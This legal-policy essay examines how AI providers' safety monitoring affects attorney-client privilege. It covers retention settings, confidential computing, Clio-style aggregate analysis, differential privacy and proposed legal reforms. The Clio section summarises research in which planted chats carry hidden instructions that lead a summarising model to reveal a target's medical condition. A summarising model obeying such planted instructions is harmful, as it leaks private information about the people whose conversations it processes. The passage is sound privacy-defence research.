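The problem is worse in a company with its own legal department. Suppose its lawyers are investigating whether the head of security took bribes, and they use a model to analyse payments and hidden messages. If the monitoring software flags their work and alerts the security team, the suspect may learn of the investigation. The company's privilege probably survives if the alert stays among employees who need it for their jobs, but the practical harm would be serious. The company should send alerts about its legal department to a designated lawyer.

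An executive who uses the company's account to prepare for a meeting with her personal lawyer is worse off than before, because her employer now holds a monitored record of her prompts and its software may show them to a colleague. Under *Asia Global* and *Holmes*, a clear warning about that monitoring could defeat her claim of privilege against the employer, even if nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has read the prompts.

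### The Justice Department's questions about ZDR

In a memorandum dated 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors how to assess the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the Department of Justice (2026) now calls "Super Intelligence". Prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it. The memorandum gives them a new reason to look at companies' retention settings.

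Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around its use of AI, and of what the system itself did. Blanche gave the example of zero data retention (ZDR), where prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

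The memorandum creates no new legal duty. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum's assurance that companies need not adopt any particular "recordkeeping procedure". A company that uses ZDR therefore breaks no rule, but it may find it harder to persuade prosecutors that its controls worked.

The risk of keeping no records depends on the task. Robinson imagines an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight, with no employee involved. If neither the provider nor the company kept records, nobody could show what the agent's instructions were. A company lawyer who asks a model to test a legal argument creates much less risk, and the need to protect privilege is a good reason to choose zero data retention. Robinson notes that it is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat retention choices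 that companies make to comply with privacy laws. The same uncertainty applies to choices they make to protect privilege.

The memorandum and ZDR conflict less than they appear to, because ZDR restricts only the provider's copy. The company can keep its own log of what its agents did while the provider keeps nothing. An opponent or prosecutor may demand that log, but the company can claim privilege over the parts that qualify for it. This will be much easier if the company stores its lawyers' prompts separately from its purchasing agents' records.

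PSP and EFS already leave monitoring records with the customer, which should help answer Blanche's questions but may not be enough on its own. Gogia warns that PSP is a way of detecting misuse, not a forensic record for the business. A rolling window also eventually deletes old traffic, so a company that expects an investigation needs to be able to copy the records first.

The alerts can count for or against the company. According to Blanche's memorandum, which Smalley quotes, detection that leads to prompt repair and self-reporting "can strongly support" a finding that a programme worked. But if a company ignores an alert, the alert is written proof that it knew of the danger. A legal department that clears a false alarm should record the decision but leave the client's secrets out of the note.

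### How the arrangements affect privilege

Plain ZDR gives an opponent the least to use against a claim of privilege. Rakoff's reasoning in *Heppner* barely applies to it, and it is the arrangement most like the computer-scanned e-mail that the New York ethics committee approved.

With ZDR and PSP, or with EFS, the law firm holds the stored record, as it would if it taped its own calls with a client. The provider's software can search the record, but its staff can't read it. An opponent who wants the text has to demand it from the firm, which knows what is privileged and can object. The millions of ChatGPT users whose conversations went into the copyright case had no such chance to object. An opponent might compare the record with the recorded jail calls in *Mejia*, but the comparison is weak, because the jail made those recordings and could play them to prosecutors.

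The label that OpenAI receives discloses a little information. "Cyber misuse, high" reveals nothing that the client said, and privilege does not usually protect the general subject of a lawyer's work, but the duty of confidentiality is broader. If a small firm has only one computer-crime client, the label and the time of the request could show that the firm was studying attack code for him. This is still a small disclosure, and a lawyer who accepts it to avoid human review has probably made reasonable efforts under Rule 1.6.

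It also leaves the provider with much less to report. An employee who sees only a label can't tell the police how the client got into the network. The police might use the label to seek a warrant for the firm's own records, but the firm would then know about the search and could claim privilege.

Private Retention is harder to defend because OpenAI holds a copy. A court could order OpenAI to preserve that copy and, if OpenAI can decrypt it, to produce it. The New York committee left room for disclosure under a court order, so an arrangement that allows human review only where the law requires it may still satisfy that opinion. But a lawyer who can choose between the two forms of PSP should use the firm's own storage for the client's description of the break-in.

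### What a careful lawyer has to do

The comments to Rule 1.6 include the cost and difficulty of a safeguard among the factors to weigh, so a two-lawyer office does not breach its duty merely because it can't qualify for PSP or run a secure cloud account. A large firm that qualifies for EFS but leaves a murder client's file under default storage would find that choice harder to justify. A firm that uses EFS also has to secure its cloud account, because someone who steals the password could read monitoring records that Anthropic used to hold.

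Where the lawyer needs informed consent, her explanation to the client will also change. Under ordinary monitoring, she has to warn him that provider staff may read a flagged conversation. With EFS, she should explain that the provider's software searches the firm's stored prompts and that the firm's own staff may read an alert. With PSP, she should add that OpenAI receives a label. She would also be sensible to agree with him in advance what she may reveal if the provider suspends the account, because she might otherwise have to ask for his consent mid-trial, while locked out of the model.

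None of these arrangements would preserve privilege under the broadest reading of Rakoff's third footnote, which is that sharing privileged information with Claude and Anthropic is enough to waive it. The provider's computers ordinarily have to hold a prompt in readable form, at least briefly, to answer it, wherever the records go afterwards. During that time the client depends on the provider's promise that nobody is reading the prompt, unless the hardware can prevent the provider from doing so.

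## Confidential computing and aggregate analysis

A server ordinarily holds a prompt unencrypted in memory while answering it, and an administrator with enough access can copy the text. Confidential computing runs the model in hardware that keeps the prompt encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator. In aggregate analysis, software reads many conversations, and the provider's staff see only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations.

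*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. Output privacy means that nobody can infer the original information from the result. A client whose conversations are monitored needs both, because secure hardware does little to protect him if the software running on it sends staff a full summary of his confession.

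### A prompt in isolated hardware

Suppose the defence lawyer in the computer-crime case uses a confidential service. Before her software sends anything, it requests an attestation from the provider's machine, a signed proof of which code the machine is running. As that code loads, the machine's chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that anyone can compare this fingerprint with the one published for the service's public source code. If the two differ, the lawyer's software should not send the prompt.

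If they match, her software encrypts the prompt so that only the code in the protected part of the machine can read it. A reseller between her and the provider passes on text it cannot decrypt. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested an Intel and NVIDIA system that protects the main processor, the graphics chips that run the model and the links between them. The graphics chips release their encryption keys only after the attestation succeeds.

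The safety classifier can run inside the same protected area as the model. It scores the lawyer's prompt, and the surrounding code releases only the answer, encrypted for her, and a label such as "cyber misuse, high" for the provider's staff. The code can then erase the prompt or, if it is needed for comparison with later prompts, store it encrypted with a key that only approved code can use.

Companies already offer parts of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Tetali argues that protected hardware gives customers a guarantee they can audit, which a written policy alone can't.

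### What the client still has to trust

Attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is harmless. If the approved code emails every flagged prompt to the safety team, the certificate is still valid. Somebody has to read the code, but the provider has good reason not to publish all of it, because an attacker with the classifier could test prompts until one passed. A sensible compromise is to keep the classifier secret but publish the code that controls what leaves the machine. If that code permits only a short list of labels, the lawyer doesn't need to know how the classifier chooses among them.

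The provider can also replace the code. Each update changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to check the new version before the lawyer's software accepts it. Miller describes public logs that keep old certificates and code changes, so an auditor can later establish which code ran on a given day.

The client also has to trust the chip, and since 2025 researchers have broken its protections several times. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone fits a small device between a server's memory and its slot. Current chips encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, and both attacks exploit that repetition to extract secrets. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a device that makes memory silently discard new data, so the processor keeps reading old data. On Intel's system they used it to forge attestation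 reports, so the lawyer's software could accept a certificate from a machine whose protection no longer works.

Intel (2025) treats physical attacks like TEE.fail as outside what its product promises to stop. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist these attacks better because the attacker has to reach the server. But the hardware is meant to keep out the company that runs the data centre, and guards offer less protection against that company because it decides who may open the servers. The client is better protected if the AI company rents its machines from a separate cloud company, because the AI company's staff then can't simply walk up to the server.

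Other attacks don't require anyone to touch the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract a root secret from a generation of AMD server chips. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection so the user checks a genuine machine but encrypts the data for a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying the certificate to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

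Ordinary programming mistakes matter too. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a security researcher describes finding a path traversal bug in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from iPhones. This kind of bug lets someone reach files outside the permitted folder. The find earned a $150,000 award.

These attacks take skill and deliberate effort. A merely curious employee can open a flagged conversation on an ordinary service in seconds, but would have to break into a confidential service to read one there. The hardware therefore protects clients much better, even though it doesn't make reading impossible.

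### What the protection costs

The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on how engineers set up the system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a bigger difference on the same chip. Two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more text per second without confidential computing, and users waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first piece of an answer with it.

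Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, measured a performance loss on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They also found high overhead when a model reads a lot of text and writes little, as a safety classifier does when it reads a whole conversation and returns a score. A small classifier that fits on one chip would avoid the encrypted traffic between chips, which causes much of this overhead. Even a 20% loss looks acceptable for legal work, where an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than the computing.

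### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
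4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster from a sample of its summaries.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

An analyst might learn that many people asked for help with eviction notices, but not who they were or what their landlords had done.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. On a similar set of chats about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. They also checked privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a specific group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They used a model for this check, but it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

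Clio's privacy protections apply in full when Anthropic studies how people use Claude in general. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found, without human readers, that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts and banned them for coordinated abuse.

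Clio also revealed that Anthropic's other classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications, combat statistics from *Dungeons & Dragons* and programming questions related to security. Those programming questions are close to what the defence lawyer asks about the seized code. Finding such mistakes may be the most useful thing aggregate analysis can do for her, because a provider that finds a group of false alarms can correct the classifier for everyone in it.

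Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that requests for professional advice, especially about law or money, were the most likely to involve consequential work. A badly worded research question can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. A safety team that relied only on these categories would have the same problem.

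Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a privacy test of the published results. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users and could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description kept some of its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

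In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how an attacker could extract a person's medical information from a system like Clio. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chats and added invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and symptoms, and plants 49 similar chats when the minimum cluster size is 50. If the target's chat is grouped with them, the cluster reaches the minimum and is kept. The attacker also hides instructions in the planted chats that direct the summarising model to reveal the target's disease.

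When tested with Claude models, an attacker who knew five of a target's symptoms and guessed only when a description revealed the disease was always right. The attacker could make such a guess for 26% of targets in a set of 1,000 chats, but for only 2% in a set of 100,000. Anthropic considers planting chats extremely difficult in practice, partly because it picks conversations at random and announces the sampling period only after a study. That is a reasonable answer for its published research, but it depends on attackers finding the work too troublesome. An opponent in a large lawsuit may have plenty of money and detailed knowledge of the client.

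### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one conversation. It requires each possible result to be almost as likely with that conversation in the data as without it:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the randomized analysis, E is any set of possible results, and x and x′ are datasets that differ by one conversation. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

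Suppose a report counts conversations about defending hacking charges. The true count is 41 with the defence lawyer's conversation and 40 without it. The software adds random noise to the count before publishing it, with ε set to 0.5 and δ to zero. A published count of 43 is then at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with her conversation as without it. A reader who thought it 50% likely that her conversation was included could raise that estimate to at most 62%.

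In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds noise when it groups conversations into clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description sees only the most frequent keywords, so it can't repeat a sentence from a client's story.

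The noise removes a lot of useful detail. At the loosest privacy setting, the system covered 72% of the topics that a version without the privacy guarantee found. At the strictest, it covered about 8%, and the number of clusters fell from roughly 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting gave a fairly loose formal guarantee. Its parameters, including the one for choosing keywords, add up to an ε of 5, which allows a result to be up to about 148 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it.

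The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, while a lawyer may have hundreds about the same client. If ε is 0.5 for each conversation, the limit for ten together is e^5, again about 148. Liu and colleagues leave protection across all of a user's conversations to future work.

### Scanning on the device and computing on encrypted data

A provider could run the classifier on the lawyer's own computer and receive only its label. But an attacker could study the classifier there or alter the software so that it never reports anything. A classifier on one device also has no access to activity on other accounts. If the main model still runs on the provider's servers, the prompt has to be sent there anyway, so on-device scanning fully protects the text only if the model also runs locally or in isolated hardware.

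Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In principle, users would not have to trust the provider's hardware with a readable prompt. Chrapek and colleagues report that such calculations can need up to 10,000 times the computing resources of ordinary ones, and that even recognising a handwritten digit can take minutes, so they consider the method impractical for language models. The result of a safety check would also stay encrypted, usually under the user's key, so the provider would have to ask a suspected attacker to decrypt it.

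### Which methods can stop one user

Differential privacy can't produce a useful alarm about a single conversation, because it limits how much any one conversation can affect the output. Suppose an alarm goes off 0.1% of the time when no conversation contains a plan for an attack. With an ε of 0.5 and a δ of zero, it could go off at most 0.165% of the time when one conversation does contain a plan. Catching that plan 90% of the time would require an ε of at least 6.8, which gives very weak privacy.

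Clio's research version has a similar limit because it discards small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A classifier running on isolated hardware can find such an example and report the account without showing anyone the text.

| Method | Can it flag one user? | What the provider's staff see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
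| Classifier in isolated hardware | Yes | A label and the account | Flaws in the code or the chip |
| Clio for research | No | Descriptions and sizes of large groups | Models have to remove private details |
| Clio for safety | Yes | Clusters linked to accounts; authorised staff can read flagged chats | Depends on human review |
| Differential privacy | No | Noisy counts and general descriptions | Loses most topics at strict settings |
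| Scanning on the device | Yes | Whatever the device reports | The user can alter the software |
| Computing on encrypted data | In principle | Only a result that somebody has decrypted | Far too slow for language models |

A provider could use isolated classifiers to stop individual attackers and publish differentially private statistics on how often those classifiers flag legal work. Lawyers would then have some of the figures they need to judge the risk, and no client's conversation would noticeably affect those figures.

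### How much a label reveals

A system with eight categories and three levels of severity has 24 possible labels. Even one label can reveal a lot to someone who already knows something about the firm. Suppose an employee of the provider knows that a small firm has taken one of ten new cases in the news, only one of which involves hacking. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chance of a "cyber misuse, high" label is 90% if the firm has the hacking case and 2% if it has another. Seeing the label raises the probability that the firm has the hacking case from 10% to about 83%.

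A series of labels reveals more. It could show when the lawyer began to examine the code and when she stopped, perhaps because her client had decided to plead guilty. Readers can also work out information that a report omits. In an example from Anthropic, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, but leaves out the high category. A reader can infer that the remaining conversation showed high frustration.

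Under Anthropic's threat model for published research, it is a harm if someone can link an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, and the safe size of a group depends on how sensitive the fact is. Labels attached to a law firm's account would do badly under that standard, because the firm is a group of one and the fact may concern a criminal charge. The standard doesn't cover Anthropic's own monitoring, but a firm could reasonably ask a provider to apply it to monitoring too.

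The provider could report a label only after several related flags, or leave out the exact time. Either change would hide some of the lawyer's work, but would also give a real attacker more time before anyone reacted. A stronger measure is to hide the user's identity. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) presents an open standard for confidential AI services that conceals who sent a prompt, including by hiding clues from timing and payment. With full anonymity, nobody could connect a label to the firm, but the provider also couldn't suspend the right account or tell that six suspicious requests came from the same person.

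### Whether machine processing is disclosure

None of the chatbot rulings so far concerned isolated hardware. A lawyer claiming privilege would argue that the provider never learned the prompt's contents, and that a classifier that erases the prompt leaves no record for staff to review, unlike the jail's recorder in *Mejia*.

An opponent could cite *Airbnb v. Tillman* and HHS's position on encrypted health records, though neither addressed whether a conversation with a lawyer remained confidential. In *Tillman*, the judge applied a clause the parties had negotiated and found that giving an AI agent access to a folder counted as submitting the files. HHS was interpreting a health regulation when it said that HIPAA covers cloud companies even if they hold only encrypted records and have no key.

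A court would probably find that scoring a prompt inside sealed hardware does not disclose its text, and that sending a label to staff discloses only the label. Footnote 3 of *Heppner*, read literally, supports the opposite conclusion. A judge who followed it would have to explain why giving text to a company that cannot read it should be treated like telling a person.

Attestation would also give the lawyer better evidence than a provider's promise. If her software saved the certificates, an expert could show which code handled the prompt and what that code could send out. The opponent's expert would respond by citing attacks such as DDRop. Those attacks alone should not defeat the claim, since courts don't demand perfect security. In the insurer's case, Jones accepted a link that was merely very hard to guess. If someone did break the hardware, the client would be the victim of a theft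 and would not have chosen to disclose anything. The claim would be weaker if the lawyer had kept using a service after learning that attackers had compromised it.

The contract still matters, because Judge Rakoff relied on what Anthropic's policy allowed the company to do with users' text. If a provider uses confidential computing but keeps a general policy that lets it collect and disclose prompts, an opposing party in a lawsuit will quote the policy. The provider should rewrite the policy to promise at least the confidentiality that the hardware enforces.

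## Rules for flagged privileged material and proposals to change the law

Most lawyers and clients do not have sealed hardware or keep monitoring records in their own cloud storage, so a provider's employee may still read some of their flagged prompts. Procedures and contracts can limit who reads a prompt and what that person does with it, but only courts and legislatures can decide whether the reading affects privilege.

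### How prosecutors screen seized files

When agents seize a lawyer's computer, someone has to review the files to identify those that prosecutors may not read. Dincher (2023), in *How to Fix DOJ Privilege Teams*, warns that privileged material taken in searches can reach government lawyers and endanger the defendant's right to effective counsel. The Justice Department therefore usually forms a filter team, also called a taint team. Jenner & Block's *The Role Government Filter Teams Play in Criminal Investigations* explains that the team's lawyers and other staff have no part in the investigation and keep privileged files away from the prosecutors.

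In *United States v. Kim*, a 2026 case in New York, prosecutors used a warrant to seek a defendant's ChatGPT prompts from OpenAI. The defence said the prompts were related to communications with counsel, but the judge refused to block the warrant. Roth and Wexler (2026) explain in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that privilege doesn't prevent a seizure under a valid warrant, though it can limit what investigators search afterwards.

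The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a filter team in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (King, 2019). Agents investigating a lawyer at a Baltimore firm and one of his clients had copied the lawyer's entire mailbox. Of about 52,000 e-mails, only 116 were to or from the client or contained the client's surname. The mailbox also held messages about other clients, some of whom the same U.S. Attorney's Office was investigating or prosecuting.

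The team, drawn from a different branch of that office and from two federal agencies, was to work as follows:

1. It set aside files it considered unprivileged and could send them straight to the prosecutors.
2. It sorted the relevant remainder into files that were wholly privileged, files with privileged passages it could black out, and files that might fall under an exception.
3. It showed the last two groups to the lawyer's own counsel and tried to agree on what the prosecutors could have.
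4. It took any disagreement to a judge.

The team could also ask the firm's clients directly to waive their privilege. After the firm appealed, the trial court changed the first step to require approval from the firm or a judge, but the Fourth Circuit still ruled against the team. King wrote that deciding what is privileged is a job for judges, and that the arrangement gave it to the executive branch. A magistrate judge had also approved the team before the search, after hearing only from the government. According to Georgetown Law's *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019*, the Fourth Circuit required the magistrate judge or a special master, a court-appointed outsider, to do the review.

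Other courts have accepted filter teams under closer supervision. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a filter procedure in 2021, and Morrison Foerster's *Search Warrants Involving Privileged Materials* (2021) described the law as in flux. Presnell on Privileges' *Fox in the Privilege Henhouse* (2022) describes a Mississippi case in which the filter team alone decided what was unprivileged and passed it to investigators, until a judge stopped and modified the process. Podgor and Metcalf's *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse* (2023) found that in high-profile cases the government largely controlled whether a filter team, a special master or a combination of the two reviewed the material.

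Judges have continued to sort seized material themselves. In February 2026, a magistrate judge in Virginia refused to let a filter team search a Washington Post reporter's devices and said he would review them personally (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge bars government from wholesale search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices*). A district judge upheld that decision (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). The case concerned press freedom, but it shows the same reluctance to let investigators' colleagues sort the material.

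### Separate review at an AI provider

An AI provider could adapt this procedure for law firms. A firm would register its account, and the provider would send the firm's flagged prompts to a small team outside its ordinary safety staff. Each reviewer would promise the firm confidentiality and check for conflicts of interest before opening any prompts.

Suppose a classifier flags the defence lawyer's prompt about the seized program. The provider tells her firm the time and category of the flag and doesn't read the text for two working days. She can explain that the prompt concerns a criminal defence, or send her technical question without the client's story. If that doesn't resolve the flag, a reviewer opens the flagged message and reads further only if that message leaves real doubt. The reviewer records a conclusion, such as "legitimate", and nothing about the client. If the firm disputes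 a finding of misuse, an outside lawyer acceptable to both sides decides, much as a special master would.

This gives the firm notice and a chance to object, which the Baltimore firm didn't get before the search. Reviewers start with the flagged text, so they don't need to copy a whole mailbox to find 116 messages. The Fourth Circuit's objection to government staff doing judges' work doesn't apply to a private company, and a provider seldom cares whether a particular defendant goes to prison.

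But the reviewers still work for the provider, which matters a great deal if the firm represents someone suing that provider. Lawyers for the authors in the copyright case could hardly let OpenAI's employees read their trial preparation, whatever the employees had signed. For such a firm, the outside lawyer should do the first reading.

Notice could also help an attacker who has set up a fake law firm. In the Baltimore case, the government similarly argued that search terms would have shown a suspected obstructor what it was looking for. A provider is better placed than the government to manage this risk, because it already holds the text and can block similar requests while it waits for an answer. It would also need an exception for emergencies, such as an apparent plan to kill someone the next day.

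Even if the team is well run, an opponent can argue that the lawyer's disclosure waived privilege, because the lawyer chose to send the prompt to a provider knowing that somebody might read it. A client waives nothing when prosecutors seize a lawyer's files, because the seizure is against the client's will.

### Contract terms on monitoring

A firm with enough bargaining power can write most of this procedure into its contract. The wording matters because general assurances of privacy can mislead. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The contract should therefore cover contractors as well as employees.

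The table sets out terms a law firm could ask for.

| Subject | Term to request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | No reading by staff or contractors unless the law strictly requires it; otherwise only by the separate team | The provider may refuse or restrict the service |
| Purpose | Flagged text used only to decide whether the account is being misused, with no training on it | The firm can't easily check compliance |
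| Notice of flags | A named lawyer hears before anyone reads the text, or within a day in an emergency | Notice may warn an attacker |
| Legal demands | Prompt notice, so that the firm can object | A court may order secrecy |
| Reports to police | Only for imminent death or serious injury, or where the law requires a report | The provider judges the emergency |
| Deletion | Flagged text erased once the review ends | A court may order preservation |

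The first row is based on the strict ban on human review that Murray and colleagues recommend. Their list also covers where the provider processes the data, which a firm with foreign clients should settle at the same time. Shumaker, a law firm, advises companies to check whether employees can connect an AI tool without approval. A negotiated contract protects little if a trainee can link the firm's e-mail to a personal account.

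The contract can also treat the tool as counsel's agent by stating that the provider processes prompts on the lawyers' instructions, to help them advise clients, and that any reviewer owes the same secrecy. The Milbank lawyers, writing in Bloomberg Government, suggest adding a notice to company chatbots that answer employees' legal questions. The notice would tell employees that the company holds any privilege and that they shouldn't ask about their own legal troubles. The model could repeat it in each session and refer employees with personal questions to an independent lawyer.

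These terms help only if they describe what really happens, and the Milbank lawyers themselves call the boundaries untested.

A contract can't make a conversation privileged against a prosecutor who never signed it, and it can't override a warrant like the one in *Kim*. If a reviewer breaks the agreement, the firm may win damages, but the reviewer will still know the confidential information. Clients on personal accounts usually can't negotiate their terms. Curl and Kshirsagar would address the data terms of those accounts through consumer protection law and further regulation. They also want bar associations to explain how lawyers can direct clients' use of AI without putting privilege at risk.

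### Federal Rule of Evidence 502

Rule 502(b), which forgives some accidental disclosures to federal courts and agencies, doesn't cover an ordinary prompt to a private company.

The rule might become useful if the provider later reports the prompt to the FBI. The text would then have reached a federal agency without the client intending it. The defence lawyer could argue that she had taken reasonable precautions and objected as soon as she learned of the report. A court might answer that the rule covers only disclosures by the privilege holder's own side. Either way, the rule wouldn't apply to a report to a county sheriff, like the one in the Florida case.

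Rule 502(d) is more promising. It lets a federal court order that a disclosure "connected with the litigation pending before the court" waives neither privilege nor work-product protection. Such an order also binds other federal and state courts. Lawyers mainly use these orders when they exchange large numbers of documents, so that a party can take back a privileged e-mail it handed over by mistake. The order can protect the party even if it was careless. Under Rule 502(e), an agreement between the parties binds only them unless the court puts it in an order.

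The rule doesn't limit who receives the disclosure. In the computer-crime case, the defence lawyer could ask the judge to order that using a named AI service on the case does not waive privilege, even if the provider scans her prompts or lets reviewers bound to secrecy read them. Her argument would be reasonable because she is using the service to prepare for a pending trial.

The other side can also argue from the rule's history. When Congress enacted Rule 502 in 2008, it explained that subdivision (d) was meant to let parties exchange evidence without exhaustive privilege checks, not to let someone share privileged material with an investigating agency while keeping it from everyone else. A judge could regard voluntary disclosure to an AI company as outside that purpose. If both sides use AI tools and ask for the same order, the judge is more likely to grant it.

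An order would still leave large gaps. Heppner used Claude before prosecutors had charged him, so he had no pending criminal case in which to seek one. A lawyer advising on a merger has the same problem. An order also only prevents waiver, so it wouldn't help if a court found that the exchange had never been privileged. Rule 502 doesn't cover a therapist's notes or stop the provider from reading a prompt. But an order is easy to request, and it is probably worth having for a lawyer already in federal court.

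### A statute on safety monitoring

A legislature could remove much of the uncertainty with one sentence: *An otherwise privileged communication does not lose its privilege solely because a service provider examines it to detect misuse.* California and New York have similar rules for electronic delivery, but neither state's rule clearly covers safety reviewers.

Like those rules, this one would be narrow. Heppner would still have to show that he was communicating with his lawyers. The usual exception for advice on a crime or fraud would remain, and a court could still consider other conduct, such as a client posting the same conversation online.

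The sentence needs more detail to work well. The New York City Bar Association argues that changes in technology affect what it means to "disclose" a secret, and scanning and reading carry different risks. The statute could protect all automated scoring but protect human review only when the reviewer is bound to secrecy and reads no more than necessary. Otherwise, a provider could call almost any reading a safety check. The statute should also specify that a provider does not waive the client's privilege by reporting to the police or reserving the power to do so.

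Robert Ward, a lawyer, has suggested a similarly limited rule that sharing a communication with a third party "essential to and in furtherance" of it wouldn't void the privilege. Like New York's statute, that wording would be hard to apply to a safety reviewer.

Courts could reach much the same result without a statute. Roth and Wexler argue that a client has to take reasonable steps to keep a conversation confidential but doesn't have to study an online service's technical fine print. But other judges may continue to follow Rakoff, and a client needs to know before starting a conversation whether it will be privileged.

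A state law wouldn't decide privilege questions in federal prosecutions, where judges apply federal privilege law. The federal courts can't change a privilege through their ordinary rule-making process alone, because such a change needs an act of Congress. Congress enacted Rule 502 for that reason.

### The case for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants much broader protection. In a post quoted by Roth and Wexler, he wrote on 5 June 2025, about three weeks after a judge ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, that the company had been thinking about "something like 'AI privilege'". He said talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or lawyer.

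The idea has practical appeal because people who can't afford professional help ask chatbots about arrests, illnesses and divorces, and they get better answers if they tell the whole story. Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn’t Be* (2026), by a lawyer with more than three decades in small practice, argues that clients' own AI research can help them and deserves protection. Privacy laws and court orders can reduce the damage from disclosure, but the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that they don't protect people as broadly as privilege does.

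OpenAI would also benefit, because a privilege would block many demands for the records the company holds. Altman's comparison is incomplete as long as OpenAI's staff and contractors can read consumer chats without owing users a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

### Robbins's case against it

In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins argues that the recognised privileges share four features: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the person who hears the secret, a protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing evidence. He finds that conversations with AI have none of these. In his view, the law protects relationships rather than functions, so a program doesn't deserve a privilege for doing an accountant's sums any more than a calculator does.

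A legislature could impose the duty of secrecy. Germany can already imprison employees of lawyers' service providers for revealing clients' secrets, and an AI privilege could apply only to companies that accept a similar duty. The human relationship is harder to create by law, but the benefit of candid advice doesn't obviously depend on it. Robbins is more convincing when he says that nobody has shown how many people would stop confiding in chatbots without a privilege, and many people already confide in them without one.

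He also fears that companies would "launder" damaging material by passing it through an AI tool and then claiming privilege. That risk is real for new conversations but smaller for existing documents. A ledger doesn't become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer, and a sensible statute would apply the same rule to documents given to a chatbot. If a product had a "legal mode", executives could also switch it on before discussing ordinary business, and judges would have to separate the real legal questions from the rest.

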